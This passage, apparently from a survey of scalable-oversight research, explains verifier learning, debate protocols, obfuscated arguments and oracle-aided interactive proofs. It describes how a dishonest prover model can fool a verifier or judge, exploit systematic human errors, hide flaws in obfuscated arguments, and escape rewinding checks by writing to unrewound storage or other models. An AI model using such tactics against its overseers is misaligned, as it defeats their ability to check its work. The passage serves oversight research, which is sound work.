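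If there are many correct arguments and the learner sees only one random example per problem, the amount of data needed can grow in proportion to |H| rather than to its logarithm. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a case in which the possible arguments fall into |H| groups and exactly one group is faulty. The learner cannot tell from correct examples which unseen group is faulty, so a verifier that accepts at least half of the correct arguments has to risk accepting the faulty group too. With a million candidates, the chance of an unsound verifier is still at least one in three after about 260,000 examples. This is a worst case. If the candidates differ only in which of 20 basic rules they permit, for instance, the data needed grows with the number of rules rather than with the roughly one million possible combinations.

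*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) deals with adaptation more directly. Its verifier keeps learning while it checks an arbitrary sequence of arguments, which the prover may have adapted to earlier verdicts. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step, if there is one. If the verifier follows the majority of the candidate verifiers that have made no mistakes so far, each mistake it makes eliminates at least half of them. Starting with a million candidates, it therefore makes at most 20 mistakes. But if it must never pass a wrong step, the worst case is about a million false alarms. Allowing one missed error reduces the worst case to fewer than 1,500 mistakes.

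*Verify to Amplify* also shows how false alarms can do less harm. Suppose the prover gets each step right 99% of the time, so only 13% of its 200-step arguments are free of errors. If the verifier checks each step as it appears and the prover retries any step that is flagged, a false alarm leads only to an extra attempt. With a false alarm rate of a = 1% and a missed error rate of b = 20%, 67% of the finished arguments are free of errors. With b = 1%, the figure is 98%. Here b matters more than a, because missed errors build up over the 200 steps.

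The verifier has to train on how the prover responds to the verifier's mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* describes a prover that behaves normally until the verifier wrongly rejects a step, and then often proposes one particular bad step. A perfect verifier never triggers this behaviour, so records of the prover working with one would not contain it. Even with the right training data, the guarantee for the finished system applies only to the same prover, on problems from the same source. If further training changes the prover, the experts have to start labelling again.

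### Whether step labels are needed at all

Labelling steps is expensive, so it would help if scores for whole attempts contained the same information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that in a statistical sense they nearly do. They start from n completed attempts, each with one total score, which is the sum of hidden scores for its N steps. The learner finds a step-scoring function whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. When the learner uses this function to estimate a new prover's average total, the error is at most a constant times

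N^(3/2) × √(C × ln(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of candidate scoring functions, and δ is again the chance of an unlucky sample. C is the largest ratio between how often the new prover takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the prover that produced the data does.

This is surprising, because a scoring function could overrate an early step, underrate a later one and still get the total right. The proof relies on many attempts reaching the same situation by different routes and continuing in different ways, so errors that cancel in one attempt won't cancel in most of the others.

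This does not show that step labels are unnecessary. For a fixed accuracy, the n required by the formula grows with N³, which is 8 million in our example. That is an upper limit, and the real need may be far lower. The theory also fits written reasoning badly. If a "situation" is all the text so far, two attempts that differ in their first line never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then compares whole attempts, and it can grow exponentially with their length. If one prover is 1.1 times as likely as another to write each of 200 steps, the ratio for the whole argument is about 190 million.

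More importantly, the theory is about achieving a high total score, which someone has to supply. An answer key gives full marks to the solution that found |x| = 5 through a backwards subtraction, so it doesn't provide the sum of the four step scores. Where answers can't be checked automatically, there is no key to provide even a total. The result is good evidence that step labels may be unnecessary for training a prover when reliable outcomes are available, but it doesn't show whether a particular argument should be accepted.

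Adaptation is also a problem here because the data are fixed in advance. If training leads the prover to steps that never occur in them, C becomes infinite and the guarantee disappears. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner collect new attempts as it improves. It shows that total scores can still be enough under a similar condition, but it also constructs a two-step problem where they are not. In that problem, the number of attempts needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with d, the number of unknown quantities in the scoring rule, while the number needed to learn from step scores grows with d². Both papers assume that the scores are correct, at least on average, and neither covers a prover that raises its score by finding wrong steps that a learned verifier will pass.

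## Theorems on debate: how a judge can rule on one step

A verifier that checks 20 random steps out of 200 catches a lone flaw only 10% of the time. Given the flaw's location, it would need to check only one step. In debate, an opponent provides that location. The opponent is a second model, rewarded when the prover loses. The judge doesn't have to trust the opponent, because the judge examines the disputed step before ruling.

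### Splitting the dispute in half

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In recursive debate, the prover splits its claim into smaller claims that together support it. The opponent picks one to contest, the prover splits that one, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge.

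Suppose a prover claims that a ledger with 200 entries closes at $9,410, when the real balance is $9,400. The prover must first state the balance after entry 100. If the opponent thinks that figure is wrong, it contests the first half of the ledger. If the figure is right, the mistake must come later, so the opponent contests the second half. Either way, the disputed stretch starts with a balance both sides accept and ends with one the opponent rejects. Repeating this step shrinks the stretch from 200 entries to one in eight rounds. The judge then has to check only one addition, such as the claim that $4,210 plus an entry of $65 makes $4,285, and can see that the total should be $4,275.

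The judge never looks at the other 199 entries. If the prover's figures are all correct, a dishonest opponent can't exploit this, because every path through the ledger ends at a correct sum. Longer ledgers save the judge even more work, since a million entries take only 20 rounds.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves a general version of this for computations that consult human judgement along the way. The judge asks people a fixed number of questions but also has to read the prover's midpoints, whose size depends on how much information passes from one step to the next. That information is one number in a ledger, but in a legal opinion it is everything established so far that later paragraphs rely on, which is much harder to state.

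Splitting a claim by topic may work better there. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this might work in software. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model traces through the function, and the second disputes one call to a library, until they disagree only about which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

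This assumes that an honest opponent can find the flaw. In the ledger example, the opponent has to add up the entries itself to know which half to contest. The 2018 theorem hides this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. They can narrow a computation of 2^100 steps down to one step in only 100 rounds, but the opponent might have to run about 10^30 steps to know which halves to pick. With unlimited computing power, the theorem covers a very large class of problems called PSPACE (those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time), but it is a poor guide to what real models could do.

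### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Irving, who had hired Barnes at OpenAI, described the experiments in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes kept finding tricks that let the dishonest side win and changing the rules to stop them, until she found one she couldn't stop.

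The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but had a mistake somewhere, and neither debater knew where. If the honest debater admitted not knowing where the mistake was, the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew there was a flaw should be able to point to it.

An obfuscated argument is one that is known to contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the idea with prime numbers, an example they credit to Barnes. Suppose a prover claims that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 90 divides it. The prover splits this claim into one about the numbers from 2 to 45 and another about those from 46 to 90. The opponent knows that 91 = 7 × 13, so it contests the first claim, and after a few more rounds the judge divides 91 by 7.

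If we replace 91 with the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each, the standard Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't find a factor. So both debaters know that the prover's claim is false. As the ranges get narrower, though, the opponent soon has to guess which one contains a factor. To do better, it would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do that.

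An opponent that guesses at every split does no better than checking one step at random. In a 200-step argument with one flaw, it reaches the flaw about once in 200 debates. Checking every step doesn't help with the prime number either, because nobody could write out a separate line for each possible factor.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscation could affect any method that uses models to help supervise other models where people cannot do so reliably, and that there is still no good solution. Irving also said that current models can argue back and forth for only a few turns before their accuracy drops. If so, experiments on today's models may not reveal the problem even if it matters later.

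### Writing everything out and checking one line

Doubly-efficient debate, the main subject of the 2024 paper, avoids obfuscation by dropping the splitting. The prover writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent names one step it considers wrong. The judge checks that step against the earlier steps it uses and rules for the prover if it is correct.

For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly faster than the length of the argument. Going from 200 steps to 400 multiplies that work by about 2.3. The number of questions the judge must answer stays the same. If the judge is always right, the honest debater always wins, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The method is called doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge need to do only a limited amount of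 work.

Obfuscation doesn't work here because the dishonest prover has to write the flaw down in a form the opponent can recognise. The theorem assumes the models can accurately predict what a person would say about any step, so an honest opponent can go through all 200 steps and find the flawed one.

Doubly-efficient debate therefore keeps the full text but has the opponent, rather than the judge, check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training a model to write contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. With their protocol, the opponent would check the whole contract for much less than a lawyer would charge, and a person would judge only a small, fixed number of sentences.

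This division of labour also corrects many false alarms. A verifier that checks every step and wrongly flags 1% of correct steps will reject most sound 200-step arguments. An opponent with the same error rate would wrongly flag about two steps in each sound argument, but it would contest only one, and the judge would examine that step and overrule the objection. Missed errors are harder to fix, because the judge never sees a flaw that the opponent has overlooked.

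Human verdicts on a step also vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a second theorem that treats each human answer as a random draw. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would say the study has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people. The prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

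Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires the argument to be robust. An argument is robust with constant K if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most ε changes the probability of the final conclusion by less than K × ε. For example, a few errors hardly affect a conclusion that depends on the average of 200 people's yes-or-no answers, but a single error reverses one that depends on whether the number of yeses is odd.

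The number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with T, so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T (about 14 for 200 steps). With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. A practical version would presumably need far fewer, but the basic guarantee is already modest, with the honest side winning at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this figure.

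The bigger practical obstacle is length. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), reasoning that is fairly short in a form an AI can judge can be far too long for the AI to write out in a form people can judge. A model that wrote a program, for instance, would have to explain how and why each part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Splitting avoids this because the models write out only the disputed part, but it brings back obfuscation.

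### Debating with probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2026 paper, the prover again splits its claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, now estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to say which is false. The prover then picks the claim where it thinks the estimate is furthest off, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. After a set number of rounds, human judgement settles the last claim.

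The payoffs are zero-sum, so whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. In each round, the prover's average gain is

weight × direction × (new probability − old estimate).

The direction is +1 if the prover said the old estimate was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The new probability of a claim follows from the estimator's figures for the smaller claims that support it. In the last round, the human verdict replaces this probability, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover also gets an opening bonus that depends on how closely the estimator's first estimate agrees with the prover's answer.

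Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 20%, then gives its parts probabilities that imply 70% for the claim. A prover that said the 20% was too low gains half of that round's weight. The estimator therefore can't gain by giving a claim a low probability and then giving high probabilities to everything that supports it.

These rules remove the advantage of an obfuscated argument. Suppose a false claim rests on ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can put the main claim at 0% and each of the ten at 90%. These figures are consistent because the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of answers, so it can specify that exactly one claim is false. Suppose the prover then picks one of the ten and says 90% is too low, and the judge immediately rules on that claim. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens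 nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average gain is therefore zero, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

### Why the argument has to be stable

An estimator can also use low probabilities against an honest prover. Suppose a true claim rests on ten true claims, all of them necessary, and each of these rests on ten more. A dishonest estimator gives the main claim a probability of 60%. It then gives each of the ten supporting claims 96% and specifies that at most one of them is false. The chance that one is false is therefore 40%, which is consistent with the 60% for the main claim. When the prover picks one of the ten, the estimator gives each of the ten claims beneath it 99.6%, which is again consistent. If the judge then confirms one of those, the estimator is off by only 0.4 percentage points.

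Whether the estimator gains by lying depends on the weights, which grow from round to round. If they double each time, the opening bonus has a weight of 1/8, and the following rounds have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. By doubting the main claim, the estimator reduces the prover's bonus by 40% of 1/8, or 0.05, and loses only 0.004 at the end. The estimator therefore gains by lying, and the honest prover gets a smaller reward than it should.

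Now suppose that errors of at most ε in each part can shift the conclusion by at most 2ε. To make 60% look consistent, the estimator has to understate some part by at least 20 points, and something beneath that part by at least 10. It still gains 0.05 at the start but loses at least 0.1 at the end, so it does better with honest estimates.

This condition is called stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimate for each part is off by at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The weights grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the estimator loses more when the prover catches it than it gained earlier. A split into ten necessary parts has ρ = 10, so doubling the weights each round was not enough.

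Stability is much easier to achieve when a conclusion rests on many independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. With 30 studies, 20 are favourable, and overturning five of those would remove the majority. The most damaging way to choose the five is at random, which affects each favourable study with probability 1/4 and always reverses the conclusion. So ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 with 300 studies.

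The 23 July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the paper's last three authors, found and fixed the error. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one part is to be true given how others turn out. The corrected definition limits changes in marginal probabilities, which describe how likely each part is to be true on its own.

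The choice of definition matters because a limit on marginal probabilities does not prevent the estimator's errors from being correlated. Suppose each of the 20 favourable studies has a 4% chance of being overturned. If these errors were independent, the chance of losing five or more would be about 0.1%. If studies can fail in groups of five, it is 16%. A stable argument has to hold even when errors are correlated in this way.

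### What instability costs

The prover may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims. The protocol then rejects a good argument, which is a failure of completeness. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, because the estimator can counter a false claim with any probabilities that the prover can't systematically beat.

The proof shows that there is always an estimator of this kind that takes fairly little computation. It starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. If the prover could gain more than a small amount δ on average against these probabilities, they must be biased in a direction that its choices reveal, so the proof corrects them in that direction and repeats the test. For a split into q parts, the number of corrections needed is at most proportional to 2^q/δ². The finished estimator applies all of these corrections, consulting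 the prover's own strategy each time, so it needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a limited amount.

The theorem has two large limitations. First, the total computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the prover can't split its claim into many parts at once. Second, nobody could carry out the corrections, because each one requires the true answers. The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists, so trainers have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

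How much the protocol saves depends on ρ. In recursive debate with q parts per split and d rounds, an opponent that guesses needs about q^d debates to catch one flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρ^d debates for a useful training signal. For ten parts, four rounds and ρ = 4, it needs about 256 debates instead of 10,000. But for a 200-step proof in which every step must hold, splitting in half at each round gives ρ = 2, and eight rounds need about 2^8 = 256 debates. The protocol then saves nothing, because it needs more debates than the proof has steps.

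### A guarantee about averages

An honest prover has an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if its splits are stable and it has the correct answer to every claim it makes. With ρ = 2 and two rounds of splitting, this is 0.125. Against a good enough estimator, any prover's average payoff is at most 0.125 times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small amount η that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. A prover that is right on 80% of questions therefore averages at most 0.1 + η, so a trainer could use the average payoff to tell whether training has worked.

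Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about equilibrium, where the prover has chosen its most profitable strategy assuming the estimator will respond as well as it can. With ρ = 2 and two rounds, a prover at equilibrium answers more than 95% of questions correctly if its arguments are stable on all but one question in 800 and it knows the relevant answers on all but one in 800. To get close to this equilibrium, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against a strong response.

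This is weaker soundness than rejecting each wrong answer with high probability. The payoff from a single debate is partly random, and only its average reliably favours the truth. That is enough to train a model over thousands of debates, but not enough for a patient assessing one treatment plan, because that plan may be among the 5% that the guarantee allows to be wrong.

### The steps nobody examines

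The LessWrong commenter who compared OpenAI's verifier with prover-estimator debate worried that debate examines only some of the claims, and it does. If each claim is split into ten parts over four rounds, the estimator gives probabilities for 40 smaller claims, and the judge rules on one of the 10,000 possible claims at the bottom level. The prover also chooses which claims to pursue, so it might seem able to steer the judge away from a flaw.

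In the example with one false claim among ten, a prover that knew which one was false could pick a true one every time and gain 0.1. But the estimator can consult the prover's strategy to find out which claim the prover avoids. It would then assign that claim a probability of 0% and the others 100%, and the prover would gain nothing. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is, it can't deliberately avoid it. Leaving most steps unexamined therefore doesn't undermine soundness on average, provided the estimator is good enough.

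The commenter's worry applies more strongly to completeness. Many mathematical proofs fail if a single step fails, so they are often unstable, and the protocol can reject them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Lean could check the mathematical parts of an argument while debate handles the less precise ones.

An every-step verifier could accept an unstable argument if its own error rate were low enough. It would also give a verdict on the particular argument and show the reader which step is wrong, and it wouldn't need two models to have reached an equilibrium. But it can only check reasoning that someone has written out in steps it can judge, so it doesn't help when the full argument is too long to write.

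The two approaches are also similar in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would involve people only during training. Afterwards the models would still debate, but users would trust the prover's answer unless the opponent pointed out a flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent would then itself be an every-step verifier, and nobody would overrule its false alarms or notice flaws it missed.

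### Whether to trust the small judgements

During training, each of these protocols relies on someone judging a small claim correctly. Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to make highly capable AI safe. *Transcript*, published by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records a 90-minute debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky began by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superintelligent AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed in depth how people could supervise such systems.

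But in the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving called the AI companies' mixture of approaches "very dicey" and said that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that such methods would work reliably on superintelligent models. The theorem on prover-estimator debate does not contradict this, because it assumes stable arguments, a prover that knows the answers, and a trustworthy judge at the end.

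The last assumption matters even though the judge rules on only one step. Suppose the judge in a doubly-efficient debate wrongly flags 1% of correct steps. If these mistakes are random, a sound 200-step argument passes 99% of the time when the judge rules on a single contested step, compared with 13% when the judge checks every step. But if the same kinds of step always fool the judge, the opponent can learn to recognise and contest them. Assuming such steps are scattered at random, about 87% of sound 200-step arguments contain at least one. The opponent wins all of these debates, so the pass rate falls to 13%, the same as when the judge checks every step.

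A dishonest prover can exploit the judge too. If the judge always accepts one of five kinds of wrong step, a prover that has learned which kind can use only that one, and the judge will accept the step even when an honest opponent points out the flaw. Asking more people doesn't help if they share the misconception. In 2024 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their theorems extend to a judge who answers some questions incorrectly, and the 2026 paper still lists systematic human error among the problems that future protocols need to solve.

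## Theorems on a single untrusted model: when steps may be skipped

Debate relies on a second model that is capable enough to challenge the prover and has an incentive to expose its errors. A developer may not have such a model, since two copies of the same model might both prefer the wrong answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore examines what a verifier can learn by questioning a single untrusted prover.

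### Why classical proofs fail with a black box

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and then accepts or rejects its claim. Computer scientists have studied these proofs since 1985, and have proved that a single prover is enough to convince a verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, the large class of problems that debate also covers in theory.

The verifier treats the computation as a set of polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 5x + 1. This makes errors easy to detect, because a mistake anywhere in a long calculation affects nearly every point that the verifier might check. Two different polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 values of x. If the prover substitutes a wrong polynomial and the verifier picks x at random from a million values, the wrong polynomial differs from the correct one at that x with a probability of at least 99.999%.

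This requires an exact rule for every step. In a non-verifiable domain, some steps instead consult an oracle, for example by asking whether a physician would consider a dose safe. Nobody has a formula for the physician's answer, so the verifier can't spread an error in it across many points. If the prover misreports that answer and does everything else correctly, the verifier can detect this only by asking the physician the same question.

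A proof method "relativizes" if it works with any oracle, which the classical methods do not. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which considers relativizing essential for any interactive proof meant to help with AI safety.

### If every answer matters, the verifier must check every answer

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no method can fix this in general. "ROM" stands for random oracle model, in which an oracle gives random answers that nobody can predict without asking. For some computations of t steps that consult such an oracle, a reliable verifier must ask it a number of questions that grows in proportion to t. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if the cheating prover has limited computing power.

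Suppose a legal opinion's conclusion is true only if experts would answer yes to all 200 of its questions. Compare a world where they would with one where they would answer no to a single question, making the conclusion false. In the second world, a dishonest prover can pretend that this answer is yes and otherwise do exactly what an honest prover would do in the first, which takes no more work than being honest. The verifier gets the same messages in both worlds, so it can tell them apart only by asking the experts that question.

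A verifier that accepts true conclusions 99% of the time and false ones 1% of the time has to tell the two worlds apart at least 98% of the time. If the no could be the answer to any of the questions, the verifier must ask at least 98% of them on average, or 196. The theorem allows a verifier to be wrong up to a third of the time, but even that verifier would need to ask 67.

This is the strongest formal argument for checking every step. It applies only to the oracle's answers, so a verifier could still use classical methods to skip steps with exact rules, such as arithmetic. But in a legal opinion, it usually takes judgement even to decide whether one paragraph follows from the previous one, so nearly every step is a question for the oracle.

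The theorem assumes that the verifier can't predict the answers, but human judgement is partly predictable. In slides about the result, Barbara and colleagues note that short proofs are easy to construct when an oracle is easy to learn, though they leave open exactly which oracles allow them. This doesn't help much with human judgement, because a model that has learned to predict what experts would say about each step is already a universal verifier, and we are worried about its error rates.

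### Robust conclusions need only a few checks

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only ε-robust computations, whose conclusions stay the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If later questions depend on earlier answers, an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the computation actually asked. For example, a false report that a patient is pregnant may change the next ten questions, but if the prover reports the oracle's answers to those ten correctly, it has given only one wrong answer.

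Now suppose that a prover lists all the oracle's answers and derives a false conclusion from them without any other mistake. If no more than a share ε of the answers were wrong, robustness would guarantee the true conclusion. So more than a share ε must be wrong, and each random check finds a wrong answer with probability greater than ε. The chance that k checks all miss is less than

(1 − ε)^k ≤ e^(−εk).

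To bring this below δ, the verifier needs about ln(1/δ)/ε checks. With ε = 10%, 46 checks leave less than a 1% chance of accepting a false conclusion. This number doesn't depend on the argument's length, so 46 checks are enough for 200 answers or 200 million. But if one wrong answer in 200 can reverse the conclusion, ε is below 0.5% and the formula gives more than 900 checks, far more than it would take to ask all 200 questions once.

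Random checks work only if the prover can't change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. The verifier also needs to know that the conclusion follows from the answers. One of the protocols handles both problems with cryptography:

1. The prover uses a hash function to compress its full list of questions and answers into a short fingerprint, which it sends to the verifier. Finding a second list with the same fingerprint should be infeasible.
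2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed conclusion.
3. The verifier picks about 1/ε random positions in the list. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

Chen and colleagues give four protocols with different trade-offs. In the table, D is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, and d is the number of levels of questions, where each level can depend on answers from earlier levels. The figures leave out constants and slowly growing factors.

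| Condition | Cheating provers covered | Questions to the oracle | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | All | 1/ε | D |
| Robust, questions in d levels | All | d/ε | d × D |
| Robust, any order of questions | Those with limited computing power | 1/ε | A fixed number |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial, no robustness needed | Those with limited computing power | 1 | A few |

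Covering provers with unlimited computing power adds a term to the verifier's own work equal to ε times the number of oracle answers times D. With a million answers, ε = 10% and D = 100, this term is about ten million operations, so the protocol saves the experts' time but not much of the verifier's. The cryptographic protocol removes this term.

One question is enough in the last row because a wrong polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point. In principle, anyone can convert a database into a polynomial. But the verifier then needs a trustworthy source that can evaluate the polynomial at any point, and nobody has such a polynomial for a physician's judgement.

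### Secret checks and signed answers

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) replaces the conversation with a short proof that the prover updates as it works. This would suit an AI system that helps someone for weeks, building on its earlier work. The verifier holds a secret key that hides which answers it will check. For robust computations, the number of checks is again proportional to 1/ε.

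A user might prefer a proof that anyone could check without a secret. Goldwasser and Kalai show that robustness alone isn't enough for this if the checking procedure is fixed, the public settings are short and the verifier makes few queries. Their counterexample is as simple as a majority vote over the oracle's answers.

They also point out that a robust final conclusion doesn't make the intermediate results robust. In a vote of 600 to 400, for instance, one wrong answer leaves the majority unchanged but makes the running count wrong. This matters for work in progress, because the verifier may certify the count before the vote is over.

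If the oracle adds a digital signature to each answer, the prover can't misreport an answer without forging a signature. The argument no longer needs to be robust, and the verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle anything. For our legal opinion, the experts would still have to give all 200 answers and sign each one, so signing saves the verifier's time but not theirs. It also doesn't help if an expert signs a wrong answer.

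### Rewinding the prover

A developer can save an AI model's exact state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build "rewindable interactive proofs".

Suppose a prover claims a conclusion based on 1,000 oracle answers. If the verifier asks for answer 17 and then answer 560, a dishonest prover can choose its second reply to fit the first. To prevent this, the verifier saves the prover's state at the point where an honest prover would have completed its list. It asks for answer 17, restores the saved state, and asks for answer 560. The restored prover has no record of the first question, so its reply can depend only on the saved state and the second question. It therefore has exactly one possible reply for each of the 1,000 positions, and these replies form a fixed list even though the prover never sent one.

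The verifier still has to confirm that the list leads to the conclusion. So that it can do this without reading everything, the prover encodes its record with an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. The verifier can then expose an inconsistency by reading a few well-chosen places. After the verifier has processed the description of the computation once, its work on each new case depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε.

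Rewinding replaces the hash function, so the guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues think this is an advantage now that AI is putting cryptographic assumptions under closer scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered arguments from October 2026 against the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. They also cite a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works if those arguments are correct.

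The guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An agent could write its reply about answer 17 to a shared file, or send it to another model, then retrieve it after the verifier restores the agent's state. The developer therefore has to block or restore everything the prover can write to, which would be hard for an agent that needs the internet to do its job.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small model that guesses a digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Each computation ran the oracle on many six-pixel views of one image and returned whether most of its guesses matched a proposed digit. The number of views ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million).

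The median ε stayed close to 0.31, and the verifier's chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion. For these values, our formula predicts about 77 questions. The verifier used a median of 74 to 80 at every size, which at the largest size was 840,000 times fewer than the full computation needed.

The savings in running time were much smaller. With 256 views, the verifier took almost 7,000 times as long as counting the votes directly. It was faster than counting only above about seven million views, and with 67 million it took 12% of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct count at the larger sizes. But this comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because each oracle answer came from a stored table in less than a billionth of a second. If each answer took a physician ten minutes, asking fewer questions would save time overall in far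 smaller computations.

The test provides very little evidence about whether real reasoning is robust, because Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which ε was at least 1/8 with 256 views. They also acknowledge that the verifier didn't really need a prover, since it could have estimated a simple majority by looking at about as many random views itself. The prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these computations did neither.

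### When the person doing the checking makes mistakes

Chen and colleagues treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, and their verifier is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the verifier is a person who may make mistakes when checking. In one example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. They then pick a requirement at random, ask the language model for the relevant entries, and compare these with the original records.

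The guarantee depends on three numbers. A correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q. The person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, and an honest model gives a usable response with probability at least a. If we assume that every botched check passes, a false claim passes one check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these bounds over all passed checks is at most a chosen error level δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the organiser then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. If acceptance takes K checks, the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)^K.

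Suppose the schedule has 100 requirements, one of which fails, and the organiser executes 90% of checks correctly. Then q is 0.99, and a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.991. For δ = 5%, the schedule must pass 332 random checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict at most 1% of the time, so checking everything takes less work and is safer here, even for an organiser who makes mistakes.

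Neither approach gives a useful guarantee for a schedule without conflicts, because the chance of getting all 200 checks right is almost zero when each has a 90% chance of being right. A careless organiser who sometimes sees conflicts that aren't there will probably reject such a schedule.

Breaking a review into smaller checks can help if each one is much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). In their example, a person who multiplies the matrices directly makes a mistake about 6% of the time, which is too often to meet a 5% limit on false acceptance. The other way is to run five quick randomized checks. Each one misses a wrong product up to half the time even when done correctly, but together they accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. The person's error rates are assumptions,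 since nobody has tested the protocol on people.

In simulations, a second language model took the person's place and asked its own questions instead of following prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers without revision, and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Questioning a model without prescribed checks may therefore be useless when the material is too hard for the verifier.

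The theorems also require a claim that is definitely true or false, so Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements. This rules out a lot of the work people want a universal verifier to check.

### A diagnosis and a legal claim

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes would reverse isn't very meaningful. They suggest we can often make a task robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works much better for some arguments than for others.

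Suppose a diagnosis requires at least 16 of 30 signs to support it, and a physician would say that only seven do. A prover that wants us to accept the diagnosis must misreport nine of the 30 signs (30%). Checking 13 signs at random then catches at least one false report with 99% probability. But if the physician would count 15 supporting signs, the prover needs only one false report, and 13 checks will probably miss it.

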